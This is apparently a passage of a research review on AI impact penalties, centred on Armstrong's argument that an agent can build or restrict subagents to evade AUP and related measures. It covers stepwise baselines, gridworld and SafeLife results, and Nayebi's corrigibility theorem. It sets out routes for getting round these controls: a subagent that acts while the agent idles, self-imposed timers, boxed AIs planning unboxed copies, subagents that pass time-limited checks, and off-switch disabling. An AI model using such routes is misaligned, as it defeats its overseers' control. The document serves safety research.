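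Turner tried to explain the intended idea without equations, using the example of a factory owner who tells a manager to make plenty of paperclips this month but threatens to fire him if he increases production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah replied that he could follow this only because the owner had named something specific that the manager mustn't do. Even then, he wasn't sure whether the ban covered repairing a broken machine, making the workers stay longer, or switching to a different source of steel to reduce defects. He also did not know what it would mean to pursue a goal such as curing cancer without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner said these were good questions and that he still had an intuition that the idea had some merit.

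### Turner's answers

Turner accepted much of this criticism but thought it applied to a different problem. He agreed that agent-reward AUP would do badly in SafeLife, a simulated environment for testing side effects, and called such approaches "wildly inappropriate" there. He had designed the new penalty for a superintelligent agent. He argued that such an agent would realise that breaking vases got it into trouble, and would avoid breaking them while people had power over it. Designers who couldn't stop it from gaining power couldn't prevent the smaller side effects either.

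This answers the objection about vases better than the one about the virus. A superintelligent agent may well avoid damage that its operators can see and punish, but an accidental pandemic could remove the operators before they could respond.

He also argued that going back to auxiliary rewards would not work for a superintelligent agent, which could get around them with a subagent or something similar. He thought the agent-reward equations closed some of these loopholes and showed what was still difficult, though he conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments against them. Krakovna granted that the equations were useful for thinking about power-seeking, but asked for a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. To pass, an agent-reward AUP agent would have to choose the first option rather than switch between the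 other two as λ changed.

When Turner finished the series of posts that included the reply, he put 65 per cent on the claim that, for superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's own attainable utility is better than penalising gains in other attainable utilities. In a later exchange about the equations, he wrote that over the previous year he had come to think it worse than penalising average gains across rewards. He was dissatisfied with equation 5 because it penalised an agent for moving towards its objective, but he still thought there might be a good way to penalise an agent for becoming more able to pursue its own goal.

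All of these equations assume that a reward function specifies the agent's goal, which he calls a misconception in a note he has since added to the posts. On his later view, reward during training strengthens some of the computations inside a system and weakens others, much as a learning rate controls how strongly each example changes the system. The trained system need not want reward at all. If he is right, designers who subtract a penalty from the reward can't assume that the resulting agent will want to keep the penalty low, or that it would build a subagent to evade it.

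## Which impact measures survive, and at what cost?

On 12 February 2020, Armstrong asked whether A can build a subagent without incurring a penalty under each impact measure, and whether having one helps A evade the penalty. A subagent defeats a measure only if the answer to both questions is yes. His answers for 20BQ, relative reachability (RR) and AUP changed over the following days. He eventually concluded that 20BQ and RR survive if the designers compare the world with one in which A has done nothing from the start, and that AUP mostly does not.

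### Building a subagent and benefiting from it

20BQ doesn't stop A from building SA, because the penalty depends on variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, which assembling a robot in a warehouse barely affects. But with a fixed baseline, SA doesn't help A avoid the penalty, because the penalty isn't indexical. Armstrong allowed that A might want to build SA somewhere so remote that its actions wouldn't measurably affect any of the variables. A would have the same reason to go there itself, so the problem is a gap in the list of variables rather than subagents.

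RR also lets A build SA, provided that the states it uses don't include details about A and any subagents. Suppose one of the states is "SA's parts are lying in a pile". Once SA is complete, A can return to that state only by dismantling SA, which takes a few turns if SA cooperates and is impossible if SA refuses. If the states describe only things like whether the vase is whole, building SA leaves them all as reachable as before. Whether SA then helps A depends on the baseline.

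Armstrong said that AUP "probably" makes building SA harder. *In theory* then described a design that avoids the penalty. Armstrong's first answer to the second question for AUP was an unqualified yes.

His final verdicts are in *Subagents and impact measures*, a page of summary tables, and *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* keeps them unchanged:

| Type of penalty | Example | Stepwise inaction baseline, no rollouts | Inaction baseline |
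|---|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | 20BQ | Fails | Survives |
| Indexical, on lost ability | RR | Fails | Survives |
| Indexical, on gained ability | The gains part of AUP | Fails | Mostly fails |

Under the stepwise baseline, all three penalties fail because A can do nothing while SA acts. If SA floods the warehouse to a depth of 30 centimetres, for example, 20BQ compares 30 centimetres with 30 centimetres, so the flood adds no penalty.

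Under the inaction baseline, 20BQ compares 30 centimetres with the dry floor of a warehouse where nobody built SA. The other two verdicts follow from Armstrong's proof about f, which shows that limiting A's losses also limits the pair's losses, but limiting A's gains restricts only what the pair actually does. AUP normally penalises both losses and gains, so the last two rows apply to it.

With noop rollouts, the stepwise baseline behaves much like the inaction baseline from the turn when A builds SA. Armstrong's *(In)action rollouts* considers rollouts under any fixed policy. In the comments, Krakovna doubted that SA could keep every auxiliary reward at its baseline value for every rollout length unless it did nothing. Armstrong replied that SA only has to do this in the hypothetical futures that the penalty measures.

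### Is the baseline to blame?

Krakovna thought Armstrong's first table mixed up the effects of the baseline with those of the deviation measure. She suspected that 20BQ would also fail under the stepwise baseline, and wondered whether that baseline caused the whole problem or measures based on an agent's options also contributed.

Armstrong had treated 20BQ as safe without considering the baseline. Five days later, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* accepted her suspicion and extended it to every measure. But his mathematical post from the same day showed that a penalty on gained ability still mostly fails when the baseline is fixed, so the baseline was not the whole problem.

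His verdict on RR with the inaction baseline stayed the same, but his reason changed. He had first described RR as an agent-independent distance between two states, which would make it non-indexical like 20BQ. The mathematical post calls it indexical, because the reachability of a state assumes that A itself takes the best route there. By this second account, RR survives only because it ignores gains. If designers changed its value-difference function to penalise gains too, the penalty on gains would be as weak as AUP's.

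The penalty can depend on A in two ways. The stepwise baseline depends on A's latest action, which lets A use SA to escape any penalty. Attainable utility and reachability depend on A's best policy, which lets A escape only a penalty on gains. Armstrong later said he was surprised that half of AUP remained intact, because he would not have expected a restriction on losing power to hold up.

### Why the same gap matters less for relative reachability

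Armstrong felt that his results undermined the spirit of AUP much more than that of RR. A commenter suggested that AUP could avoid the problem by using auxiliary reward functions that each reward only one state, which would make attainable utility a measure of reachability. The reply was that the two measures already have the same formal problem with excess power. The problem affects them differently in practice because AUP is meant to keep the agent's power low, while RR is meant to keep it high.

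Suppose A is two moves from putting the vase on the shelf, and an independent SA is one move away. For A alone, the reachability of "vase on shelf" is 0.81, and so is the attainable utility for a single reward of 1 in that state. For A and SA together, both figures are 0.9. Neither measure counts this gain of 0.09. RR isn't meant to count it, but AUP is. Changing the rewards therefore fixes AUP only if the designers also stop penalising gains, which would remove the penalty on gaining power.

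This is the main drawback of RR. An agent that took over the whole warehouse would incur no penalty under RR if it could still reach every state as easily as before. The commenter also mentioned that A can't observe everything in the real world, so under either measure it would be limiting changes in its *beliefs* about what it can reach, and those could be wrong.

### What a fixed baseline costs

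The surviving designs all need a baseline that doesn't reset, which brings back offsetting. Turner's 2018 post listed the absence of offsetting as a requirement for an impact measure.

In the rescued-vase example, suppose RR counts a single state, "vase broken", which the idle world reaches when the vase falls off the belt. After the rescue, A could still reach that state in three turns, so with γ = 0.9 its reachability is 0.729 instead of 1. The loss is 0.271, and with a penalty weight of 0.5, A incurs a penalty of about 0.136 on every turn that the vase stays whole. A can avoid this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. If A earned a reward on every turn that the vase was whole, rather than once for the rescue, it would keep the vase off the belt as long as that reward was more than 0.136.

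Krakovna, posting as Vika in July 2020, preferred this change to removing every incentive for offsetting, which is when an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. Designers want some offsetting, such as closing the front door or braking for a pedestrian. Offsetting is bad only if the effect being undone was the point of the task. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both good and bad offsetting. The inaction baseline allows both and relies on the task reward to prevent the bad kind. She thought this was reasonable because designers can't list everything an agent should not do, but they already have to specify what it should do.

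For designers who can't write such a reward, she suggested a hybrid that restarts the baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward, then runs it forward with the agent doing nothing. This removes the incentive to put the vase back, as long as task rewards are rare and mark real progress. She said the hybrid would still need rollouts at each reset and at the end of the task to catch delayed effects.

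The hybrid looks much weaker against subagents, although Krakovna's post does not discuss them. Suppose SA presses a button that gives A its first task reward. The baseline then resets to a world that already contains SA. If A does nothing afterwards, SA behaves the same way in the actual and baseline worlds, so the penalty is zero, as under the stepwise baseline. The rollout at the reset could still penalise A once for what SA was going to do. Only the original inaction baseline keeps comparing the world with one without SA.

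The inaction baseline is also harder to use in ordinary reinforcement learning. Standard methods assume the *Markov property*, which here means that the agent can compute the penalty from the previous state without knowing how it got there. An inaction baseline also depends on how many turns have passed, because the idle world keeps changing. Krakovna offered two modifications:

- The designers pick one state at random from a simulation of the idle world and use it as the baseline throughout.
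- They compute a single penalty at the start, by simulating the agent's policy and the do-nothing policy for the same random number of turns and comparing the results.

The second needs a complete model of the environment, whereas a noop rollout needs only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

A fixed baseline also penalises A for how people respond to its work. If a robot delivers a box and a worker unpacks it, the box is still sealed in the idle world, so the robot has some reason to keep the worker away. The designers also have to choose when the idle world begins. In an experiment they can use the start of the episode, but a robot that works for years has no obvious starting point.

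One commenter, adamShimi, asked whether a measure should also judge the baseline, since doing nothing is sometimes right but can also mean failing to brake and killing a pedestrian. Krakovna answered that the baseline represents what happens by default, as if nobody had deployed the agent, and that deciding what *should* happen usually takes human input specific to the situation. adamShimi then proposed comparing both braking and doing nothing with the present state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner liked this baseline but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. For example, if an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every turn the agent is on and γ is 0.9, a running agent that can avoid shutdown has an attainable utility of 10. Letting its operators switch it off would reduce that value to 0 and incur a penalty of 10.

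### What twenty billion questions costs

20BQ avoids the indexical problem by describing the world directly, so its designers have to decide what to describe. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* rules out variables that are too closely connected with whether the AI is on, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. A whole county's consumption might work if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The paper also allows loose definitions, because the penalty only needs enough variables to constrain the AI. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange doesn't exist.

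Armstrong and Levinstein expect evasion to become much harder as the list of variables grows, because the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. The number of combinations of values grows exponentially, so thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion combinations.

The designers must also choose how to measure the distance between the two worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the largest difference in the probability of any one combination, and say that softer versions could work too. The largest difference can be tiny even when the AI's impact is large. Suppose that with the AI off, each of the thirty variables is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others. Each combination then has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI seizes control of ten variables and sets them all to yes, about a million combinations remain possible, each with a probability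 of about one in a million. The largest difference is then about one in a million, even though the AI controls a third of the list. If the designers instead added up the changes in each variable's probability, the same takeover would score 5, because ten variables would each change by 0.5.

Chance effects also complicate impact measures. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, which leads the voter to change sides and decide a very close election. They don't want to count this as high impact, because many trivial events could have done the same. Their penalty therefore compares probabilities, so it covers only effects that someone could have predicted. The comparison world, in which the AI is off, must also be chosen carefully, because if the signal that turns on the AI fails, people will probably just try again and that world will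 soon contain a running AI.

They also consider comparing the two probability distributions by general features, such as their means, variances and peaks. This would not require a list of variables, but the designers would have little idea what the comparison was measuring.

Measures based on ability were partly an attempt to avoid such lists, but it is unclear how far they can. Commenting on Krakovna's July 2020 post, Armstrong argued that an impact measure needs to distinguish a pedestrian who dies from a pigeon that flies off the road. Krakovna replied that AUP and RR already do this, because killing a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, asked whether counting lost options could reproduce people's detailed views about the relative value of humans, cats and pigeons. Krakovna agreed that designers probably couldn't do entirely without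 information about these views, but hoped that agents could learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world. The designers could then use it to set the weights on different states or rewards.

Turner accepted that preventing some side effects would require this kind of information. For example, a vase breaking on the other side of the planet may not change the agent's attainable utilities at all. He cared more about stopping catastrophic power-seeking, which he thought designers could do without such information, if they could do it cleanly at all.

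### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

In October 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived a penalty from a simple assumption about why side effects matter. After the present task, people may want the agent to do something else in the same world, starting from whatever state it has left behind. They therefore give the agent an additional reward for its ability to do an unknown second task. In the simplest version, each possible task i is to reach a particular goal state, and the additional reward is

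r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Here β is the weight on future tasks, F(i) is the probability of task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that task's goal state, as in RR. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because 1 − γ is taken to be the chance that the task ends on any given turn. An appendix to *Be Considerate* (2021) restates this version and also considers γ = 1, where the additional reward is zero on every turn except the last.

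This version gives the agent a reason to interfere. Suppose the world changes permanently from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it, as when a customer eats the sushi. From state 0 the agent could do the task in either state, but from state 1 it could do only the task in state 1. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent prevents the change whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1), where F(s) is the probability of the task in state s and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the agent interferes unless the task in state 1 is at least ten times as likely as the task in state 0.

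To prevent this, they add an imaginary reference agent that starts each future task from the baseline state. The real agent gets the reward only when both have reached the goal, and whichever arrives first has to wait. If the real agent is n steps away and the reference agent n′ steps away, the value in a deterministic world is

γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γ^n′)

The agent gains nothing by keeping the sushi from the customer, because the reference agent can't reach a state where the sushi is uneaten. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, no policy earns more of this additional reward than the baseline policy.

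Tests of the future-task method used small grid worlds and ten sampled future tasks. An agent rewarded only for keeping its starting state reachable avoided the vase but pushed a box into a corner, because it could not avoid moving the box irreversibly. The future-task agent with a baseline avoided both side effects and left the sushi alone. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest level, which had three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation averaged about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent with no additional reward.

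The paper doesn't discuss subagents, but Armstrong's theorem about the value-difference function f covers the method in a deterministic world. Write x = γⁿ − γ^n′ for the agent's excess power on one task. Then

min(γⁿ, γ^n′) = γ^n′ − max(0, −x)

The agent can't change γ^n′, because Krakovna and colleagues run the baseline from the start of the episode. The other term, RR's penalty on losses, never increases as x increases, as the theorem requires. If an independent SA smashes a vase that A could have shelved in two moves, the value for that task drops from 0.81 to 0, just as it would if A had smashed the vase.

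In a world with chance events, the value depends on the whole distribution of arrival times, not only on the difference in expected values, so the theorem doesn't apply as stated. Its reasoning probably still applies, because the pair remains at least as capable as A. Choosing the right baseline is harder. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, but it should not break the vase in the other 90 per cent either. It therefore needs a baseline in which chance events turn out as they did in the actual run. A simulator can provide this by reusing its random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside simulation.

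Like RR, the method doesn't limit gains. If A builds an obedient helper that could shelve the vase in one move, A's own value for that task rises from 0.81 to 0.9, but the reference agent still needs two moves, so the additional reward stays at 0.81. The version without a baseline would reward A for the extra 0.09, so A would have a reason to build the helper even if its current task didn't need one.

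## How strong are the assumptions, and has the argument been tested?

For Armstrong's argument to work, A must plan almost perfectly and be able to write any program into SA. SA must be able to tell which goal A is pursuing and keep many attainable utilities steady at the same time. No one has proved that a capable agent couldn't meet these conditions, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether one would.

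### Planning and programming

In practice, A or its designers must estimate A's attainable utilities, and Armstrong's construction works as described only if the estimates account for SA's program. Suppose the warehouse robot builds the helper that would fall apart if the robot turned to an auxiliary goal. If the estimates included the helper's capabilities but ignored its program, the penalty would be the same as for an obedient helper, 0.261 instead of zero.

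A poor estimate could therefore protect the designers by accident, but it could also hurt them. An estimator that had never encountered a helper might value an obedient one no more than its unassembled parts. A could then build the helper without penalty and would not need a clever program.

Turner pointed out that the argument enlarges A's set of actions. Armstrong replied that his description already covered this, since A can manipulate anything in the eight squares around it, but he agreed that it was worth saying. His reply is fair for a robot with arms and a pile of parts, but it wouldn't apply to an agent that can only move in four directions. An agent that writes code and starts new processes already has the actions it needs.

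### How does the subagent know what the agent is pursuing?

A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* noticed that the definition of SA's behaviour might be circular. SA's behaviour depends on whether A is doing what is best for the auxiliary reward R, but what is best for R depends on how SA behaves. The commenter asked for a proof that someone could implement the definition without the circularity.

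Armstrong answered that A can predict SA's reactions because it wrote SA's program, and that SA can run the same calculation to check whether A's behaviour is optimal for R. He added that A could let SA read A's mind. The response was that mind-reading "violates the cartesian assumption", so nobody can yet reason about it formally.

Q-values depend on the Cartesian assumption that an agent stands outside its environment and affects it only through its actions. To calculate Q_R(s, a), we hold the state s fixed and ask what A could earn under different policies. If SA can read A's policy directly, changing that policy changes SA's behaviour before A acts, so the state and action no longer determine what happens next.

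Armstrong then gave a version in which SA doesn't need to know anything about A's goals. A programs SA to get out of the way if A starts moving. In Armstrong's grid, the best policy for R is always to head for the red button, so any other behaviour shows that A isn't pursuing R.

This answers both objections in the grid. The program refers only to A's moves, so we can write it down first and then work out A's best policy for R without circularity. The program is harder to apply in richer worlds, because one move may fit several goals. If the warehouse robot steps left, it may be heading for the charger or the vase. The commenter suggested labelling each of A's actions with the reward it is maximising, assuming A can't lie. Announcing the reward is an ordinary action, so it keeps A separate from its environment. But if the announcement takes a turn, SA has to make up for the delay.

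### Matching many values at once

Armstrong concedes that the constraints add up, especially when there are many auxiliary rewards. They cover the agent's power, the subagent's power, their joint power and the orders the subagent may obey. He adds in a footnote that building the subagent probably uses up resources, which the subagent has to compensate the agent for, and that the agent could carelessly build the subagent where it blocks the agent's path.

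He answers that A also has many more actions in a complex world. He gave Krakovna a better answer, which is that building SA only has to incur a lower penalty than other ways of doing the task.

The usual scaling makes this easier. Suppose SA gets each of thirty attainable utilities wrong by 1 per cent. The errors can't cancel, but the scaled penalty is only 0.01, which lowers A's reward by about 0.007 at the default λ of 0.67. The warehouse robot's careful step towards its charger lowers it by 0.035, five times as much. Even if SA let three of thirty equally large utilities fall to zero, A's reward would drop by only 0.067, about as much as for two careful steps.

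### From a grid to a superintelligent agent

These answers make the construction plausible, but they don't show that a capable agent could usually carry it out. Armstrong argues that it usually could, because no one has proved this impossible and because he, a human, has already found programs that work in some worlds.

This is weak as a prediction because Armstrong designed the worlds himself, with one auxiliary reward and the parts for building SA within A's reach. In a richer world, both A's options and the constraints on SA increase, and he gives no way to tell which increases faster. The lack of an impossibility proof is also weak evidence when few people have looked for one.

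The argument is stronger as a warning to designers. They would be relying on AUP to restrain an agent that can search for plans better than they can, so they need some reason to believe that no plan for getting around the penalty exists. Armstrong's examples show that the formula alone doesn't provide that reason.

Another commenter on the same post doubted that any simple measure would hold up in complex environments. People use a complicated set of rules to decide who is responsible when, for example, a couple's son breaks a vase, and the commenter expected that a robust impact measure would likewise have to encode specific facts about its environment. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a "red herring" and writing that there was already evidence that simple measures scale to complex environments. The experiments with AUP support him on side effects, but they didn't involve subagents.

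### What the gridworld experiments measured

Turner and colleagues used five small gridworlds. The agent could move up, down, left or right, or do nothing, for at most 20 turns. It earned 1 for completing its task, and the experimenters recorded a penalty of 2, which the agent never saw, if it caused a particular side effect. They compared full AUP with relative reachability, an ordinary reward-maximising agent, and versions of AUP with one design choice changed:

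| Gridworld | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary agent |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing human | Ordinary agent |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Ordinary agent, relative reachability, AUP without rollouts, AUP with a starting-state baseline, AUP on losses only |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Relative reachability, AUP with an inaction baseline |
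| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | AUP with a starting-state baseline |

Full AUP, with the stepwise baseline, noop rollouts and a penalty on both gains and losses, passed all five. It planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The version without rollouts had no such model and learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. Its results are averages over 50 trials, each with new auxiliary rewards that gave every state a random value between 0 and 1.

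In the Correction results, a version of AUP that penalized only losses disabled the off-switch, while full AUP left it alone. The penalty on gains therefore made the difference, which bears on Armstrong's argument because an independent subagent can get around that penalty.

In the five gridworlds, the agent could push, block or remove objects by touching them, but it could not build another agent. Adding a build action would not have been enough to test the argument. In Armstrong's short corridor, a subagent that takes five turns to build presses the blue button on turn 14, too late for a planner that looks nine steps ahead to count the reward.

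### The Game of Life experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple patterns can grow into complicated ones, so a small disturbance may spread. A program generates the levels, and the benchmark scores agents on reward and side effects. The first agents trained on it did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

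*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to these levels with a single randomly generated auxiliary reward. The agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with what the paper describes as a modest drop in performance. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents this as a demonstration that AUP scales to complex environments.

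The agents in these levels couldn't program a second agent either. Using one auxiliary reward may even make the workaround Armstrong describes easier, since the subagent then has only one attainable utility to keep steady. A single reward is convenient for avoiding side effects, but designers worried about subagents would want many varied rewards. The 2020 paper warns that developers "should not blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty".

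Others are less confident that impact measures will scale. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes them as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. Existing measures need to observe the state of the world, but advanced agents work in open-ended settings that nobody can observe completely.

### The 2023 review

In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel accept Armstrong's conclusions about penalties on gained and lost ability, but they offer no new proof or experiment.

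They add that A could persuade a human to act for it instead of building anything. A would then need no parts or programming, but it would lose precision. A person who would carry out any request raises A's attainable utilities just as an obedient helper does. A person who cares only about the primary goal might leave them almost unchanged, but A can't program that person to cancel out the remaining changes.

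Naiff and Goel also qualify the claim that relative reachability still works when subagents are involved. If a subagent helps A become powerful enough to do drastic things without losing access to any states, the penalty on lost ability may remain intact but restrain A very little.

A can also avoid the penalty if it calculates it with its own model of the world, because it then gains from believing that its impact is low. Naiff and Goel found little research on this problem. Their open questions include whether impact measures fail once an agent is capable enough, and whether a restricted system such as a language model could also bypass them. For language models, they suggest learning a measure of impact from human ratings, but warn that the model might learn to manipulate the measure.

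### Nayebi's theorem about agents that create agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) formally treats both AUP and subagents. A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or shut it down. One standard criterion for corrigibility is that any subagents must also respect shutdown commands.

Nayebi's agent plays a game in which it can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. It maximises a weighted sum of five terms, which reward deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The weights are spaced so that no gain on the task can outweigh a safety term. The low-impact term is the negative of

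BeliefAUP = (1/k) Σᵢ |E_∅[uᵢ(S)] − E_a[uᵢ(S)]|

where the k functions uᵢ give each state S a value between 0 and 1. E_∅ is the value the agent expects after doing nothing for a turn, and E_a is the value it expects after its action. The formula uses expectations because the agent can't observe the whole state. In the 2025 version, doing nothing leaves the world frozen. The version that Nayebi published in workshop proceedings in February 2026 lets people and the environment carry on, which is the stepwise inaction baseline.

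uᵢ needn't be an attainable utility, although Nayebi presents the penalty as an extension of AUP. The examples include whether the off-switch works, whether the agent's values are unchanged, and the highest probability with which someone else could switch the agent off within a set number of steps if the agent does nothing. With these choices, the penalty depends on facts about the world and on what others could do, so it is closer to 20BQ than to Turner's formula. Designers could make the penalty indexical by setting uᵢ to A's attainable utility for some reward.

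In the framework, an agent creates subagents through an action called *spawn*, which starts a new process from source code, model weights or a prompt. The state includes a list of all active subagents. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every spawned agent to allow shutdown, leave the off-switch alone and spawn only agents that do the same. Theorem 3 covers agents that can spawn others, but it defines *spawn* so that the new agent inherits all five terms from its parent.

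The theorem limits the probability that, at any point in T rounds, the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or incurs a low-impact penalty:

Pr(failure) ≤ ε · C_Δ · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

Here ε combines errors in the learned values and in planning, and C_Δ is smaller when the safety terms outweigh the others by more. A perfect agent has ε = 0 and never fails.

The conditions are much stricter than they look. Each safety margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest total reward available in a round. One of those margins is always smaller than the weight on low impact, and B is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The gridworld agents used γ = 0.996. A small γ also weakens the limit. With γ = 0.05 and five rounds, the sum in brackets is about 168,000, so even tiny errors could make the limit useless.

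Armstrong's construction falls outside the theorem's assumptions. In it, A chooses SA's program freely, and the program has to leave SA unrestrained once A is clearly not pursuing an auxiliary reward. If SA inherits a low-impact term that applies to its own actions, as Nayebi seems to intend, it is as restricted as A and there is no reason to build it. If the inherited term still referred to A's abilities, Armstrong's problem could return. The theorem therefore assumes that designers already control what A can build, and Armstrong thinks AUP fails to provide that control.

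A could also try to build a subagent through ordinary actions, such as writing files, that don't count as *spawn*. Nayebi's agent would have to wait for human approval before each action, so the protection would come from the human, not the impact penalty. Listing all active subagents in the state also assumes that someone can recognise them, a problem Armstrong suspected was unsolvable in general.

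Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but a subagent programmed to behave well until the check ends would pass. For example, Armstrong's simplest subagent, which does nothing for two turns and then acts freely, would pass a two-step check.

### Impact penalties on language-model agents

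No published work up to October 2026 appears to test Armstrong's argument on language-model agents. The closest is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which replaces AUP's Q-values with scores that can come from several overseers, such as smaller models. Its method raises the penalty's weight after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a safe one. In its experiments, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on a modified set of software-repair tasks. The method also reduced ethical violations in text-based games while preserving most of the reward, and the violation rates closely matched the chosen targets.

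The overseers could inspect a subagent's code directly, so this penalty need not depend on what A could do. But its statistical guarantee assumes that a sufficiently cautious agent soon stops causing harm, and a subagent could break this assumption. Suppose the overseers miss the danger and the agent starts a process that causes harm on every later turn. The system would raise the penalty's weight until the agent did nothing, but the process would continue and the harm rate would approach 100 per cent. The software-repair tasks were independent, so nothing the agent started in one could affect the next.

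Some recent work also keeps the baseline that Armstrong criticised. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline partly because it gives zero penalty for not acting, the same property that lets A stand still while SA works.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies several language-model agents that grant each other favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. When the experimenters penalised harmful favours, the rate of harm in cases set up as traps fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the rate at which agents granted favours overall also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. The penalty was based on harm to others and didn't depend on any agent's attainable utility. Designers can therefore penalise what cooperating agents do to a third party, with some loss of useful help. However, all the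 agents in the experiment existed from the start, and none had built another to escape a penalty.

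## Is the fault in subagents or in measuring what the agent could do?

The fault lies mainly in measuring what the agent could do. Armstrong came to see the subagent as one case of a wider problem. When a penalty depends on an agent's possible future actions, the agent can lower it by restricting those actions, without building anything. Subagents still make the problem harder to fix, because designers have to define what an agent is before they can count a subagent's abilities.

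### The robot that cannot turn

Armstrong asks even readers who skip parts of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* to look at this point. The restriction can be physical, be in the agent's program, or just close off some later option.

His example reuses the short corridor, which runs past the red button to the blue one. If A walks down it in the ordinary way, its attainable utility for the auxiliary reward R rises from 0.43 to 0.9, and it incurs a penalty for the gain. Suppose A has no parts for a subagent within reach.

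Suppose A first disables its ability to change direction while walking. It can go straight on to the blue button, but it can't step south onto the red one. Its attainable utility for R never rises above the baseline, so a penalty on gains stays at zero. If disabling itself takes one turn, A presses the blue button on turn 10 for a reward of 0.35. Building a subagent over five turns would have earned A only 0.23. A has walked through every square that the penalty was supposed to keep it out of, so a penalty meant to stop A from gaining the power to press the red button now only stops A from pressing it.

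This crude restriction fails if the designers penalise losses too, because A has given up any chance of reaching the red button. A subtler one works. Suppose A fits itself with a timer that delays every move towards the red button, so that A always needs exactly eight turns to get there. Its attainable utility for R is then:

| A's position | Free to turn | Unable to turn | Delayed by the timer |
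|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Four moves from the red button | 0.66 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Just above the red button | 0.90 | 0 | 0.43 |

With a penalty on the absolute difference, the robot that can't turn gets a penalty of 0.43 every time step, while the robot with the timer gets none. On the map without the one-way door, this holds all the way to the blue button.

A timer is enough for one button, but with thirty auxiliary rewards, A would need a delay of the right length for each and a way to make up any ability it lost in the meantime. A second machine that watches A and responds can do both, which is why Armstrong calls the subagent a particularly clear illustration that allows "very fine manipulation of the restrictions". A commenter on *Appendix* described an asymmetry that, according to the reply, is part of the explanation. When A calculates its penalty, it imagines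 changing its own goal but treats the subagent's behavior as known, so it can choose a subagent that responds suitably to each imagined change.

If Armstrong is right, banning agents from building subagents wouldn't fix AUP. An agent that can't build them, such as a robot without arms or a program that can't start other programs, could still disable some of its own options.

But his diagnosis doesn't explain every failure. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, even twenty billion questions (20BQ) fails, though it doesn't measure anybody's possible actions. It fails because SA can press a button while A stands still, which A couldn't achieve just by restricting its own movements. Armstrong's 2015 post *The subagent problem is really hard* gives more cases of this kind. An AI told to achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles can use a few of them to create a subagent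 without that limit. A boxed AI that only answers questions can stay in its box and plan an unboxed copy of itself. These rules limit what the AI actually does or uses, so it would gain nothing by restricting its own abilities. They fail because they apply to one named system and not to anything it starts. AUP has this weakness as well as the one that the robot in the corridor exploits.

### An agent sealed inside its subagent

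The limiting case is Armstrong's silent A, boxed inside an SA that would obey it only in circumstances that never arise.

The warehouse example can be changed to show what the penalty then measures. Suppose A is a chip inside a large machine and can make one of two requests over a single wire. If A asks for the vase, the machine will put the vase on its shelf exactly two turns later. If A asks for the charger, the machine will carry A there in exactly three. A's attainable utilities are therefore 0.81 and 0.729, the same as when A was a small robot with nothing built around it, so the penalty is zero for both gains and losses, even against a fixed baseline. It stays zero however the machine runs the warehouse, as long as the machine can still meet either request on time and doesn't shelve the vase or go to the charger unless A asks.

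Suppose someone now cuts the wire. A was never going to use it, so everything in the warehouse goes on as before. But A can no longer get either reward, and the penalty rises from zero to 1.539 per turn.

Armstrong concludes that this SA is simply A with fewer restrictions. It has to keep down only d, the penalty on what it will do, and d doesn't stop it from amassing power. (He calls d strictly smaller than the original penalty D, although his proof shows only that it is never larger.)

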